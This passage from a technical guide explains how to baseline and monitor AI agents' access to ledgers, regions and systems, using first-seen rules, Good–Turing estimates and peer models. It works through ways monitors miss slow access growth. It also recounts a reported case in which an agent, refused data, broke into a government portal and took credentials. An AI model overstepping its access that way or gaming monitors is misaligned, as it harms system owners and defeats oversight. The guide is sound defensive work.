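The study is a limited guide to current agents. Its models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the frontier, and even its hard tasks averaged only three tool calls. Yagubyan recommends comparing just the first two calls of a run with a reference, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there, but runs that short had few later calls in which a first difference could appear. The invoice agent makes about 400 accesses a night, and the Singapore read could be any of them,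 so checking only the first two could miss it.

Variation in order also matters less than it may seem, because an agent that reads the Irish ledger before the German one on Tuesday and after it on Wednesday still reads the same set of ledgers. A company can test the claim about predictability by comparing how many new resources its agents and its clerks each open in a month while doing the same job.

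### What the baseline should contain

Here is a possible baseline for the invoice agent on the morning of 6 October, just before the run that read the Singapore ledger. It covers the previous 30 nightly runs, but keeps dates of first use even if they are earlier.

| Resource and action | Accesses | Runs | First use | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read German ledger DE-01 | 6,900 | 30 | 9 February | 5 October |
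| Read Irish ledger IE-01 | 3,600 | 30 | 9 February | 5 October |
| Read Irish ledger IE-02 | 54 | 7 | 29 September | 5 October |
| Read invoice inbox | 1,410 | 30 | 9 February | 5 October |
| Create file in payments folder | 30 | 30 | 9 February | 5 October |
| Read six archive folders in the inbox | 1 each | 1 each | September | Same day |

The first column lists every resource the agent has accessed, which is enough to detect a first access. The counts show how well established each resource is in the baseline. Dividing accesses by runs gives a normal rate, about 230 reads per run for the German ledger, so the monitor can flag a run with 4,000. The last column distinguishes resources the agent uses nightly from those it stopped using months ago.

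To detect new data paths, the monitor should also store pairs of source and destination, because a list of individual resources does not show when the agent combines familiar ones in a new way. A baseline of pairs takes longer to fill, since ten sources and eight destinations allow 80 pairs, most of which the agent will use rarely or never.

Some detectors also learn the order of steps. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that reconstructs the structure of an agent's calls from gateway logs and derives rules about which steps must come before others. In one test during a technology company's red-team exercise, the researchers swapped the last two steps of a workflow, which delayed a verification step and left reports incomplete or corrupted. A baseline that lists only the tools an agent uses would have missed the swap, because the tools were the same. If an agent's order of steps varies from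 run to run, the rules should cover only the steps whose order matters, such as approval before payment.

Simple measures can work better than elaborate ones. The Salesforce team scored the complexity of database queries, expecting attackers to write complicated ones. It dropped the score because agents write their own queries and the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Counts of calls and of access to sensitive fields worked better, according to the summary of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. Retraining took a third of the time once the team stopped joining several metadata tables to compute its measures.

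### Judging whether the history is long enough

A baseline is too short if the agent still regularly does legitimate things that are missing from it. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, measures this from the log itself. Let $N$ be the number of accesses in the log and $n_1$ the number of items that occur in it exactly once. The chance that the next access is to something unseen is then about

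$$P(\text{unseen}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

If an item appears only once in the log, the access to it would have looked new to a baseline built from all the other accesses. This is true of exactly $n_1$ of the $N$ accesses.

The same result follows from probabilities. Suppose each access is an independent draw in which item $i$ has probability $p_i$. The expected number of items seen exactly once is

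$$E[n_1]=\sum_i N p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

Dividing by $N$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, the chance that an access is to an item absent from $N-1$ earlier draws. For a long log, the difference between $N-1$ and $N$ is negligible.

The invoice agent made 12,000 accesses in 30 days, and six items, the archive folders, occur once. The chance that its next access is to something new is therefore about 6/12,000, or 0.0005. At 400 accesses a day, that gives

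$$0.0005 \times 400 = 0.2$$

first-seen events a day, or one every five days. Across 200 such agents, it comes to 40 a day, all from agents that may be working as intended.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how many of these events the company can review. If it can review ten a day, each agent can produce at most 0.05 a day, which corresponds to 1.5 items seen once in 12,000 accesses. Waiting longer may help. After 90 days the agent would have made 36,000 accesses, and four items seen once would meet the target. If there were 18, the estimate would still be 0.0005, because the agent would have kept accessing new things at the same rate.

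The company could also define items more broadly. If it treats all archive folders as one item, the agent has read that item six times and $n_1$ falls to zero. This is probably harmless for old invoices in the same inbox. Treating all ledgers in the accounting application as one item would have the same effect on the number of alerts, but it would hide the Singapore read.

An estimate from six items is rough. If such counts vary as random, independent events do, a count of six is compatible with a long-run average of about two to 13, or between 0.07 and 0.44 events a day for this agent. An agent with a count of zero may still open something new. To forecast across the fleet, the company should add up each agent's count of items seen once instead of multiplying one agent's figure by 200.

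The formula also treats each access as an independent draw, but agents work in bursts. Suppose the invoice agent had read each of the six folders 50 times on a single night. No folder would have been seen exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, even though the agent had opened six new folders within a month. Counting runs instead of accesses corrects this. If $m_1$ items occur in exactly one of $R$ runs, the expected number of new items in the next run is about $m_1/R$. Here that is 6/30, or 0.2 a night, however many times the agent read each folder within a run.

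A simple way to check the estimate is to build the baseline from the first 23 days and count the events in the last seven that would have been new. If the estimate is one or two events and the log contains 15, the company should use the log's count.

### Month-end, quarter-end and changed tasks

The accounting calendar causes the most predictable failures. A 30-day window nearly always includes a month-end, but only about one in three includes a quarter-end and one in 12 a year-end. The Good–Turing estimate can't account for work done only at those times, because it assumes that tomorrow's accesses come from the same mix as those in the log.

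The invoice agent's window, from 6 September to 5 October, includes the end of the third quarter. By late December, a rolling 30-day baseline will no longer include that quarter-end. If each of the 200 agents then opens three ledgers that it uses only for the quarterly close, the company will receive 600 first-seen alerts in one night instead of the estimated 40, and the same will happen in March.

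Rates have the same problem. The Salesforce system scores each session by how many standard deviations it lies from the agent's history. Suppose the invoice agent's nightly reads of the German ledger average 230 with a standard deviation of 40. A month-end run with 600 reads is $(600-230)/40$, or more than nine standard deviations above average, even though the agent did the same month-end close last month.

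The monitor needs at least 13 months of dates and a label for the kind of day, so that it can compare a quarter-end with earlier quarter-ends. The raw logs may not go back that far (Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days), but the baseline can store a short summary of each run. A year contains only four quarter-ends, so any estimate based on them is rough. For example, if two ledgers each appeared at only one of the four, $m_1/R$ predicts an average of half a new ledger at the next. The finance team's closing checklist is likely to be a better guide to which ledgers the agent will need.

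People cause similar problems on a less regular schedule. A healthcare security leader quoted by Pogorelec described authorised users who log in several times over three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Their return looks suspicious if the system's baseline no longer includes their earlier logins.

When an agent's tasks change, the estimate of normal access becomes wrong, and these changes follow no cycle that the monitor could learn. The invoice agent used the second Irish ledger because of a decision by its owner, which could not have been predicted from the agent's September log. Updating the declared scope can inform the monitor of such decisions.

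### New, short-lived and updated agents

Everything an agent does on its first night is new, so early alerts are noisy. The Salesforce team expects this to last about 14 days and advises warning analysts, who may otherwise lose trust in the system immediately. The 14-day figure seems to be a rule of thumb. According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an online reference page, no published study has established the best warm-up period for different kinds of agents. A 14-day warm-up would often miss a month-end. It makes more sense to end the warm-up when $m_1/R$ falls to a rate that the company can review.

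Suppressing all alerts during those days would be a mistake, since a badly configured agent is likely to misbehave from the start. The monitor can check access against the declared scope without any history. On the first night, it can record first use of the German and Irish ledgers, which are in scope, without raising an alert, and still raise one for Singapore. The histories of peer agents can also help show whether a first access is expected.

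Exabeam warns that many agents exist for one operation and disappear before they have a usable history, and Pogorelec cites a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The company should keep one shared baseline for all short-lived agents created from the same template for the same task. If a thousand such agents have read only the German ledger, the company can compare the next one with that history as soon as it starts.

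After an update, some of that history may no longer apply. A new model may take different steps, a new prompt may change the task, and a new tool may give the agent access to new systems. Discarding the baseline after every update, though safe in theory, would keep an agent in warm-up permanently if the company edited its prompts every two weeks and each edit started a 14-day warm-up. The resources that a task needs usually change less than the way the agent works, so after a new prompt or model, the company can keep the set of permitted ledgers and relearn rates and the order of steps. When it adds a tool, it should update the declared scope in the same change.

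It can also run the old and new versions on the same past invoices in a test copy of the systems and compare which ledgers they open. One run of each is too few because agents' behavior varies so much between runs. Ten runs, the number Yagubyan used, would show common differences but would have about a 90% chance of missing a workaround that happens once in 100 runs.

An agent's behaviour can change without an update. An O'Reilly article on authorising agents describes a hypothetical research agent that passes review and, six weeks later, sends a growing share of its queries to search services outside its original profile. The agent has accumulated memory and context that affect its choices, but nobody has attacked it or changed the model. A monitor that relied only on version labels would miss the change.

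The article suggests watching the *entropy* of an agent's tool use, a measure of how widely it spreads its activity:

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of activity that goes to tool $i$. The same formula works for ledgers. An agent that makes two-thirds of its reads in the German ledger and one-third in an Irish one has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If Singapore takes 10% of the reads and the others keep their proportions, entropy rises to 1.30, which is easy to notice. If Singapore takes 1%, it rises only to 0.99. Entropy is useful for broad shifts in behaviour, but a list of ledgers seen is much better at catching a single new one.

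### Misconduct learned as normal, and gradual expansion

A baseline also treats any misconduct in the agent's history as normal. For example, if an agent began reading data from Singapore every night after a faulty set-up in March, those reads would become part of its baseline. Collecting more history only makes them look more normal, and comparing the agent with its peers does not help if they share the faulty settings.

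Someone who knows the task should therefore review the baseline before the monitor relies on it. The invoice agent's baseline has 11 items, which its owner could check in a few minutes. The items seen only once deserve the most attention because they determine the Good–Turing estimate, and because any access caused by a single successful prompt injection during the baseline period would appear among them.

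If the monitor adds each new resource to the baseline as soon as the agent uses it, a resource is permanently accepted even when nobody reads the alert, and with 40 alerts a day some will go unread. It is safer to record "seen" and "approved" separately, so that the Singapore ledger remains unapproved until somebody decides whether to approve it. Refused attempts also need a separate list. Otherwise, ten failed attempts to open the payroll system could make the eleventh, successful one look familiar.

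Gradual growth in access can avoid alerts. Suppose the invoice agent reads 5% more supplier records each week, and the monitor raises an alert when a run exceeds the average of the previous 30 days by 50%. Because the average rises too, each run is only about 11% above it, and the monitor never raises an alert. After six months, the agent reads more than three and a half times as many records as it did at the start. If the monitor had kept comparing runs with the original average, it would have raised an alert in the ninth week.

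The spread to new resources is more visible, but easy to excuse. An agent that opens one more ledger each month produces 12 alerts in a year, and a reviewer may find each addition reasonable. The reviewer has to compare the current list with the one from a year earlier to see that the agent's access has grown from three ledgers to 15.

Old behaviour should also expire. If the company moves the first Irish ledger to another agent in June, a read by the invoice agent in November may be a sign of stolen credentials or of an old configuration that someone has restored. A baseline whose entries never expire would accept that read. A single expiry period of 60 days would catch it, but would also flag every ledger that the agent opens only at year-end. The monitor can avoid this by comparing the time since last use with the item's own past gaps, so that it flags a read after 60 days of disuse if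 the agent used to read the ledger nightly, but not if it reads the ledger every January. Long disuse is also a good reason to remove the permission.

### Rolling, fixed and declared baselines

A rolling baseline covers a recent period and moves forward each day, as Salesforce's does. A fixed baseline is a snapshot that somebody approved. A declared baseline comes from the written scope and needs no history. The table compares their results for the invoice agent, assuming a 30-day rolling window, a February snapshot that the company has not updated, and the written scope, which limits each run to 5,000 records.

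| Event | Rolling | Fixed | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First read of the second Irish ledger, after its owner added it to the scope | Alert | Alert, repeated until someone updates the snapshot | No alert |
| Nightly Singapore reads since March | No alert by October | Alert | Alert |
| Quarter-end ledger that is in scope | Alert every quarter | Alert, because February had no quarter-end | No alert |
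| Records read grow by 5% a week from 400 per run | No alert | Alert in the ninth week | Alert after about a year |
| 4,000 records read in one run, against a usual 400 | Alert | Alert | No alert |

The declared scope is the best guide to which ledgers the agent may use, but it is a weak guide to how much access is normal, because its limits have to allow for the busiest legitimate night. The rolling and fixed baselines are better for measuring quantities. The rolling baseline adjusts to ordinary changes in workload, but it also adjusts to slow growth, which the fixed baseline catches. Keeping all three takes little extra effort because they use the same access records.

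The O'Reilly article proposes comparing a sliding window of live behaviour with an approved baseline, and responding to small changes with closer monitoring instead of suspending the agent. It treats some drift as legitimate adaptation, so somebody must renew the baseline periodically. Renewal can hide gradual expansion. At 5% a week, the number of records accessed grows by 89% in a quarter, and if an owner approves the new level without looking at the old one, later behaviour is compared only with the higher level. The renewal form should show the previous and original snapshots next to the current figures.

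## Detecting access to new systems and ledgers

The simplest detector that uses a baseline is a first-seen rule. It raises an alert when an agent does something that its baseline doesn't contain. For the invoice agent, the rule might look like this:

```text
for each access record r:
    key = (r.agent, r.system, r.ledger, r.action)

    if r.result is "refused":
        add r to refused_attempts
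        go to the next record

    if r matches an exclusion that is still in force:
        save key and r.time in seen_keys
        go to the next record

    if key has an open alert:
        attach r to that alert
    else if seen_keys has no entry for key in the past 400 days:
        open an alert for key with severity(r)

    save key and r.time in seen_keys
```

The *key* is the combination of fields that the monitor treats as one item. If an agent acts for several people, the key must also include the user's name. The look-back window is 400 days, so a ledger that the agent opens only at year-end does not count as new the following year. A ledger that the agent stopped using months ago does not count as new either, so a separate check has to detect when the agent returns to it.

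Exclusions cover changes that the company already knows about. If it renames all its ledgers over a weekend and each of the 200 finance agents reads three of them, the rule will raise 600 alerts on the next run, none of them for new access. A table that maps old codes to new ones prevents this. An exclusion should expire on a set date and list exact keys, because one that covered the whole accounting application would also hide the Singapore read.

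If the invoice agent reads the Singapore ledger 300 times in a night, the rule opens one alert and attaches the other 299 reads to it. The alert stays open until somebody decides what to do.

### The level at which an access is new

Whether an access counts as new depends on the key. Suppose the Irish subsidiary keeps two ledgers, one for its local accounts and one that follows the group's accounting standard, and the invoice agent has read only the local one. The table compares three accesses under increasingly detailed keys.

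| Key | Reads the Singapore ledger | Reads the second Irish ledger | Posts an entry to the German ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and application | Old | Old | Old |
| Agent, application and legal entity | New | Old | Old |
| Agent, application and ledger | New | New | Old |
| Agent, application, ledger and action | New | New | New |

A key based on the legal entity detects the Singapore read without raising an alert about the second Irish ledger, which may suit a company whose subsidiaries keep several parallel books. Only the most detailed key detects that an agent has started writing to a ledger it had only read before.

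Some requests don't name a ledger. A supplier search with the company field left blank may cover every subsidiary's ledger, and a consolidated report may draw on 30 ledgers while the application logs only the report's name. If the monitor treats a blank field as an ordinary value, the agent's first blank search raises one alert that doesn't identify the ledgers searched, and later blank searches raise none. It is safer to expand a blank field into all the ledgers the search can reach, and to keep a list of the ledgers each report uses.

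More detailed keys also produce more alerts. With 30 ledgers and four possible actions, each agent has one key at application level, 30 at ledger level and 120 when the key includes the action. The company can compute the Good–Turing estimate for each candidate key from the same log to estimate how many alerts the extra detail would add. It could also use the detailed key only for actions that change something.

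### Reading a ledger and posting to one

Reading a ledger discloses information, and nobody can undo that. Posting an entry changes the books that other people and programs rely on. A false supplier invoice in the German ledger can lead to a payment, a wrong tax return or misstated accounts. Accountants can usually reverse the entry, but the company may already have paid the invoice.

Opening another ledger is also easier to explain innocently than posting an entry. An agent looking for a missing supplier may open other ledgers, but it is harder to think of a reason for an agent whose task is to match invoices to post anything. A possible severity scale for the invoice agent follows.

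| First-seen event | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the second Irish ledger after its owner added it to the scope | Note only | The owner expected it |
| Reads the Singapore ledger | Medium | Out of scope, but the books are unchanged |
| Posts an entry to the German ledger | High | Out of scope, and the accounts change |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Critical | The next payment may go to the wrong account |

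The severity scale needs exceptions for sensitive data. A first read of the payroll ledger could reveal every salary in the company, so it should probably have a higher severity than a draft entry that a person must still approve. Drafting, approving and posting should be separate actions in the key. If the application logs them all as "update", the monitor can't detect when an agent that used to prepare entries starts approving its own.

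### Using peers to predict a first access

A first-seen rule treats every new key as equally surprising. In *First-time Access to an Asset*, Lin (2017) calls it an open secret among analysts that such alerts produce many false positives, because people change projects and new servers replace old ones. Lin, the chief data scientist at Exabeam, describes two ways to adjust an alert using other users' histories. The monitor raises the alert's risk if none of the person's peers has ever used the server, and lowers the risk or drops the alert if everyone's past behaviour would have predicted the access.

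The prediction uses the access histories of similar agents, much as a film recommendation uses the viewing histories of similar people. Suppose two agents have read the same five ledgers, and one of them also reads a sixth. When the other agent opens the sixth for the first time, the access is less surprising than if no similar agent had used it.

Exabeam makes this prediction with a *factorisation machine*, a model that estimates how well the features of a user and a resource go together. Its standard form is

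$$\hat y(x)=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,x_i x_j.$$

Each $x_i$ equals one if the pair has a particular feature, such as a given user name, department or server name, and zero if not. The weight $w_i$ reflects how common access is among pairs with that feature. Each feature also has a short vector, $v_i$, and the product of two vectors is large when their features tend to occur together in past access. The model learns the vector for "accounts payable" from everything that department has used, so it can estimate access for combinations that do not appear in past access.

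*Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* (Lin, 2022) reports a test of this method on human users, not AI agents. Exabeam's researchers had presented the method at a workshop in 2017. They started with real first-access alerts of four kinds and asked how many the model could suppress. They had no confirmed attacks to test against, so they assumed every real alert was benign. They created synthetic malicious alerts by pairing users with resources that, for example, neither the user nor the user's peers had ever accessed.

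| First access to | Benign alerts suppressed | Synthetic malicious alerts kept |
|---|---|---|
| A machine, through Windows sign-in protocols | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| A machine, for a shared file or printer | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| A network zone | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| A program on a user's computer | About 50% | About 90% |

Lin suggests the result for programs was weaker because attackers and ordinary users run many of the same ones. The best predictions came from describing each person's peers by both department and Windows security group.

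The near-perfect detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the attacks. The model predicts access from what peers have accessed, and the synthetic attackers accessed resources that no peer had, which should be the easiest cases to detect. An attacker who used a stolen account to open resources that its owner's colleagues use every day would look much more like a benign first access. The test also assumed that all real alerts were benign, so it would count suppressing an alert about a real intruder as a success.

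The invoice agent might also have too little history for the method to apply, since it uses only three ledgers, an inbox, a payments folder and a few archive folders. The researchers removed users who had accessed very few resources, along with resources that very few users had accessed, and left the alerts about those users in place. Even if the method halved the 40 daily first-seen events estimated for a fleet of 200 invoice agents, a team that can review ten a day would still receive 20.

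A smaller fleet may not need a model. The monitor could instead attach a count to the alert, such as "11 of 38 invoice agents have read this ledger". A reviewer can check a count more easily than a score, and can also ask whether the 11 agents share a misconfigured template. With either method, a prediction from peers shouldn't override the agent's declared scope, because a ledger that other invoice agents normally read may still be off limits to this one.

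### Deriving a score for surprise

*Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard, 2020) uses a related model whose score takes only a few lines to derive. The model was developed for people's accounts and the computers they connect to, but the mathematics is the same for agents and ledgers.

The model gives agent $i$ a vector $a_i$ and ledger $j$ a vector $b_j$, both made of non-negative numbers. It assumes that the number of accesses, $N_{ij}$, follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events, with an average equal to the product of the two vectors:

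$$N_{ij}\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}),\qquad \lambda_{ij}=a_i\cdot b_j=\sum_r a_{ir}b_{jr}.$$

Repeated accesses complicate the counts. A program that checks a server every minute produces thousands of them, although one would be enough to establish that it uses the server. The researchers therefore keep only whether there was at least one access, $A_{ij}=1$, or none, $A_{ij}=0$. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of no accesses is $e^{-\lambda_{ij}}$, so

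$$P(A_{ij}=1)=1-P(N_{ij}=0)=1-\exp(-a_i\cdot b_j).$$

Suppose the invoice agent has the vector $(0.8, 0.1)$ and the second Irish ledger has $(0.5, 0.2)$. Their dot product is $0.8\times0.5+0.1\times0.2=0.42$, and the score is $1-e^{-0.42}=0.34$. If the Singapore ledger has the vector $(0.02, 0.1)$, the dot product is $0.016+0.01=0.026$, and the score is also about 0.026, so the agent's first read of the Singapore ledger is much more surprising than its first read of the Irish one.

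The model learns these vectors by starting with rough values and adjusting them until pairs that occurred in the log have high probabilities and other pairs have low ones. Agents that use similar ledgers end up with similar vectors. In this example, the first number might reflect work on European supplier invoices, but the numbers aren't labeled, and an analyst may find no simple meaning for them.

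The method also runs quickly on large networks. A pair with an access contributes $\log(1-e^{-\lambda_{ij}})$ to the log-likelihood, the quantity that measures how well the vectors fit the log, and a pair without one contributes $-\lambda_{ij}$. Adding these up and rearranging gives

$$\log L=\sum_{i,j:\,A_{ij}=1}\log(e^{\lambda_{ij}}-1)-\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j b_j\Big).$$

The first sum covers only the pairs that occurred. The second term covers all pairs at once, because adding the $a_i$ and the $b_j$ separately and then taking one dot product gives the same result as adding up every product $a_i\cdot b_j$. The computer therefore doesn't have to go through the millions of pairs with no access.

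A score of 0.026 is the chance of at least one access in a period as long as the model's training period, not the chance that the access is innocent. If all 200 finance agents had that score for the Singapore ledger, the model would predict that about five of them would read it in such a period. A low score can put an alert near the top of the queue, but in a large fleet, surprising accesses will happen regularly even when nothing is wrong.

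### Results from the Los Alamos network

Sanna Passino and colleagues tested the model on 90 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They fitted it to the first 56 days and tested it on days 57 to 82. One data set linked users to the machines they connected to (destinations), and the other to the machines they connected from (sources).

In the training period, 11,688 users made 82,517 distinct links to 3,801 destination machines. The test period had 76,240 links, of which 11,418 were new. A first-seen rule keyed on user-machine pairs would have raised an alert for each new link, or about 440 a day.

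The researchers measured how well the model predicted new links using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen link that occurred a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that never connected. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUC for new links to destinations | AUC for new links to sources |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson matrix factorisation | 0.954 | 0.898 |
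| The same, with known attributes of users and machines | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| Logistic matrix factorisation | 0.954 | 0.843 |
| Number of connections per user and per machine | 0.725 | 0.704 |

The attributes included a user's job and location, and a machine's type, location and subnet (its section of the network). They helped a great deal for sources, where no small group of popular machines dominated, but hardly at all for destinations. Job title and the machine's location were among the most useful. For an agent, the equivalents might be its task and the subsidiary that owns the ledger, which a good inventory includes.

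The model includes attributes by adding a term to the average. If $\phi$ is the learned correction for a certain combination, such as invoice agents and European ledgers, the score becomes

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=1-\exp(-a_i\cdot b_j-\phi).$$

When there are several attributes, the model adds one correction for each combination that applies. These corrections also help with agents and ledgers that have no history. The researchers gave each new user or machine the average vector from the training period and used its attributes to distinguish it from the rest. Suppose the company opens a French ledger and gives it an average vector of $(0.1, 0.1)$. The invoice agent's score is then $1-e^{-0.09}$, or about 0.09. A correction of 0.4 for invoice agents and European ledgers raises the score to $1-e^{-0.49}$, or about 0.39.

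In the test, attributes raised the AUC for new users from 0.734 to 0.931 on sources and from 0.968 to 0.978 on destinations. For new machines, the AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.911 on sources but only from 0.818 to 0.827 on destinations. The result for new machines as destinations is the weakest, and it is also the closest match to an agent opening a newly created ledger. It would be better to get information about the French ledger from the finance team than to have the monitor predict who is likely to read it.

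A seasonal version of the model, which treated weekdays, weekends and alternate Fridays separately, predicted new links slightly better. The AUC rose from 0.871 to 0.893 for destinations and from 0.850 to 0.857 for sources. The seasonal model did slightly worse across all links, possibly because it had less history to learn from for each type of day. A model with a separate category for quarter-ends would have even less.

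Most of these figures measure how well the model predicts ordinary activity. During the test period, the laboratory's security team attacked its own network, and the researchers checked whether the scores could identify the compromised sign-ins. The version of the model with attributes did better, especially on sources. All the accounts were user accounts. Some of the traffic came from computers signing in automatically on people's behalf, but no language model was choosing where to go next.

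### Microsoft's detections for agents

Entra has built-in versions of some of these checks, which detect when an agent accesses unfamiliar resources or when its access attempts fail. Microsoft suggests that a failed attempt may mean an attacker is *replaying* the agent's token, or presenting a stolen copy of it to another service.

All of Entra's risk detections for agents currently run offline, meaning Entra calculates the risk after the sign-in. An administrator can set a policy that blocks high-risk agents, but the policy can act only after that calculation. Suppose the invoice agent signs in to the payroll system for the first time at 02:14 and finishes its run at 04:00. If the detection arrives later that morning, the policy may stop the next night's run, but the agent will already have read the payroll data and written its file.

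Offline detection is still useful for catching repeated access or an intruder who keeps using a stolen credential, but it is a poor safeguard against a single payment. For actions that are hard to reverse, the tool gateway should check the declared scope before the call goes through. The slower comparison with history can run afterward.

Entra's sign-in records also don't show which ledger an agent opens, so its detections would not flag the agent reading the Singapore ledger. If the accounting application lets the agent sign in but denies it access to that ledger, the denial may appear only in the application's own log. To detect either the read or the denial, a company has to write its own rule using records that identify the ledger.

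Entra keeps risk detections for up to 90 days, much longer than it keeps sign-in records, so an investigator may find an old detection but not the sign-in that caused it.

### A refusal followed by another route

A single refused request usually means little, because a permission may have lapsed or the agent may have used the wrong ledger code. The agent's next action is more informative. It might stop, report the problem, or ask its owner for access. If it looks for another way to reach the same data, it is not treating the refusal as a limit.

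An incident in Australia in 2026 followed this pattern. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The agent was therefore not a deployed product. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

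OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

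Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the portal refused the agent some information and the agent then "scaled the fence". The agent ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and Australian officials said it is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

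| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The agent accesses the portal | 19 June, about 4 to 5 am in Canberra (18 June in the United States) |
| OpenAI discovers the access | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, while OpenAI's statement says mid-August. By TechRadar's count, 84 days passed between the access and the notification. OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia did not detect the incident before the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI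 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should have treated the denied access and the new attempt as a red flag instead of background noise. The Institute could observe failed attempts and Services Australia could observe an unusual request to its portal, but neither could connect the two. OpenAI could, because it ran the agent and its records covered both sites. A company that deploys an agent across several suppliers' systems is in the same position as OpenAI.

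Failed access attempts are easy to overlook. When the incident became public, Marles said the agents' contact with the Institute and two state agencies appeared "entirely normal" because only public information seemed to be involved. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also tried and failed to bypass the Institute's access controls. A log of only successful requests would have omitted those attempts and supported Marles's initial description.

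A rule for the invoice agent could use the list of refused attempts from the first-seen rule:

```text
when access a succeeds:
    look for an earlier refusal f by the same agent
        in the same run, or in the past 30 days
    if a reaches the data that f asked for
       and a uses a system, tool or credential new to the agent:
        open an alert with high severity
```

Suppose the accounting application refuses the agent's request for the Singapore ledger, and four minutes later the agent reads last night's backup of the same ledger from a reporting database. On its own, the second access is just another first-seen event, and a peer-based score might suppress it if other finance agents use the reporting database, but the earlier refusal is a reason to review it promptly.

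The rule also searches past runs because Arora warns that monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts. When an agent tries only one new route a night, no single run looks suspicious. If the agent delegates work, the search should include refusals that its sub-agents received, since the second attempt may come from a different identity.

Recognising "the data that $f$ asked for" is hard. Matching on the ledger code works if the backup carries the same code, but it would have missed the Medicare case, in which the agent moved from one organisation's statistics to another's. A looser rule could flag any first-seen access within 20 steps after a refusal. This would catch more workarounds, but it would also flag more agents that had simply moved on to the next invoice.

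The monitor can remove some of that noise by separating kinds of failure. A "not permitted" error reflects a limit that somebody set, while "not found" and "try again later" errors usually don't. An agent that tries a second server after a timeout is doing what its developers wanted. The company can also list approved alternatives, such as a public download page for the agent to use when a query tool refuses a request.

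Nobody has published figures on how often a refusal followed by a new route is harmless. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review that, according to Information Age, covered billions of runs. Many of the other runs presumably included a refusal and a harmless second attempt. A company can estimate its own rate by running the rule on a month of old logs before turning on alerts.

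## Detecting activity in new regions

A first-seen rule can include a region in its key, but it must treat the regions of origin, storage and processing separately, because they appear in different log fields and change for different reasons. Most of the field names below come from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Region | Where to find it | Ordinary reasons for a change | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
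| Origin of the request | The caller's internet address (`sourceIPAddress` in AWS logs, `callerIp` in Google's findings) | A new proxy, a switch to a standby data centre, a vendor that moves its servers | Someone is using stolen credentials |
| Storage of the data | `awsRegion` for data held in AWS; for a ledger, its entry in the company's inventory of systems | A new subsidiary, a migration | The agent is reading data outside its task |
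| Processing by the model | `inferenceRegion` in AWS logs | Automatic routing, a change of model | Data has left the area where it has to stay |

One access can be new in one of these senses and routine in the others:

| Event | Request from | Data stored in | Model runs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent reads the Singapore ledger | eu-west | Singapore (new) | eu-west |
| A thief in Singapore reads the German ledger with the agent's credentials | Singapore (new) | eu-central | No model involved |
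| The cloud provider sends one of the agent's model requests elsewhere | eu-west | eu-central | eu-central (new) |

A monitor with a single "region" field will probably store the origin there, because that is what sign-in logs record, so it will miss the first and third events.

A rule keyed on ledgers already detects the Singapore read, but the monitor needs the storage region to detect when a familiar ledger moves. If an administrator migrates the first Irish ledger to servers in Singapore, the agent still reads IE-01 every night, and only the storage region changes. To catch that, the monitor should take each ledger's location from the hosting system's current settings, because a list entered by hand before the move would still show Ireland.

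### From an internet address to a place

An internet address doesn't contain a location. Registries allocate blocks of addresses to network operators, and geolocation companies compile tables that assign each block to a country and often a city, using registration records, locations that operators publish, and measurements of how long signals take to reach a machine. To locate a request, the monitor finds the smallest block in the table that contains its address. If the table assigns a large block to Germany and a smaller block inside it to Ireland, the monitor treats an address in the smaller block as Irish.

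The table can be out of date, or it can list an operator's head office instead of the machine's location. Even a correct table locates only the last machine that passed the request on. Microsoft gives the example of a user who seems to sign in from New York and London within an hour because they used a VPN, a service that forwards traffic through a server elsewhere.

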